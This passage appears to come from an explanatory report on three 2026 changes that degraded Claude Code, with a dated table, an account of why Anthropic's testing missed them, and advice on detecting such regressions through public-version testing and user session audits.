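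| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 | April 7 |
| A bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | March 26 | April 10 |
| An instruction to write shorter replies | April 16 | April 20 |

Neither Anthropic's tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems at first. Many employees used a different build from the public, and the bug appeared only when someone left a session and later resumed it. The instruction had passed several weeks of testing, but one test in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop.

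All three changes affected Claude Code but not the API, so an outside test of the API would have missed them. To find such problems, testers have to use the public version of the product with its default settings, and include long and resumed sessions.

Users' own records can also help. InfoQ (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that the agent had begun to edit code more readily and do less research first. The timing and symptoms fit Anthropic's account, but a change in the kind of work could also shift these figures. Rerunning some of the same tasks on an older version would help separate the two explanations.
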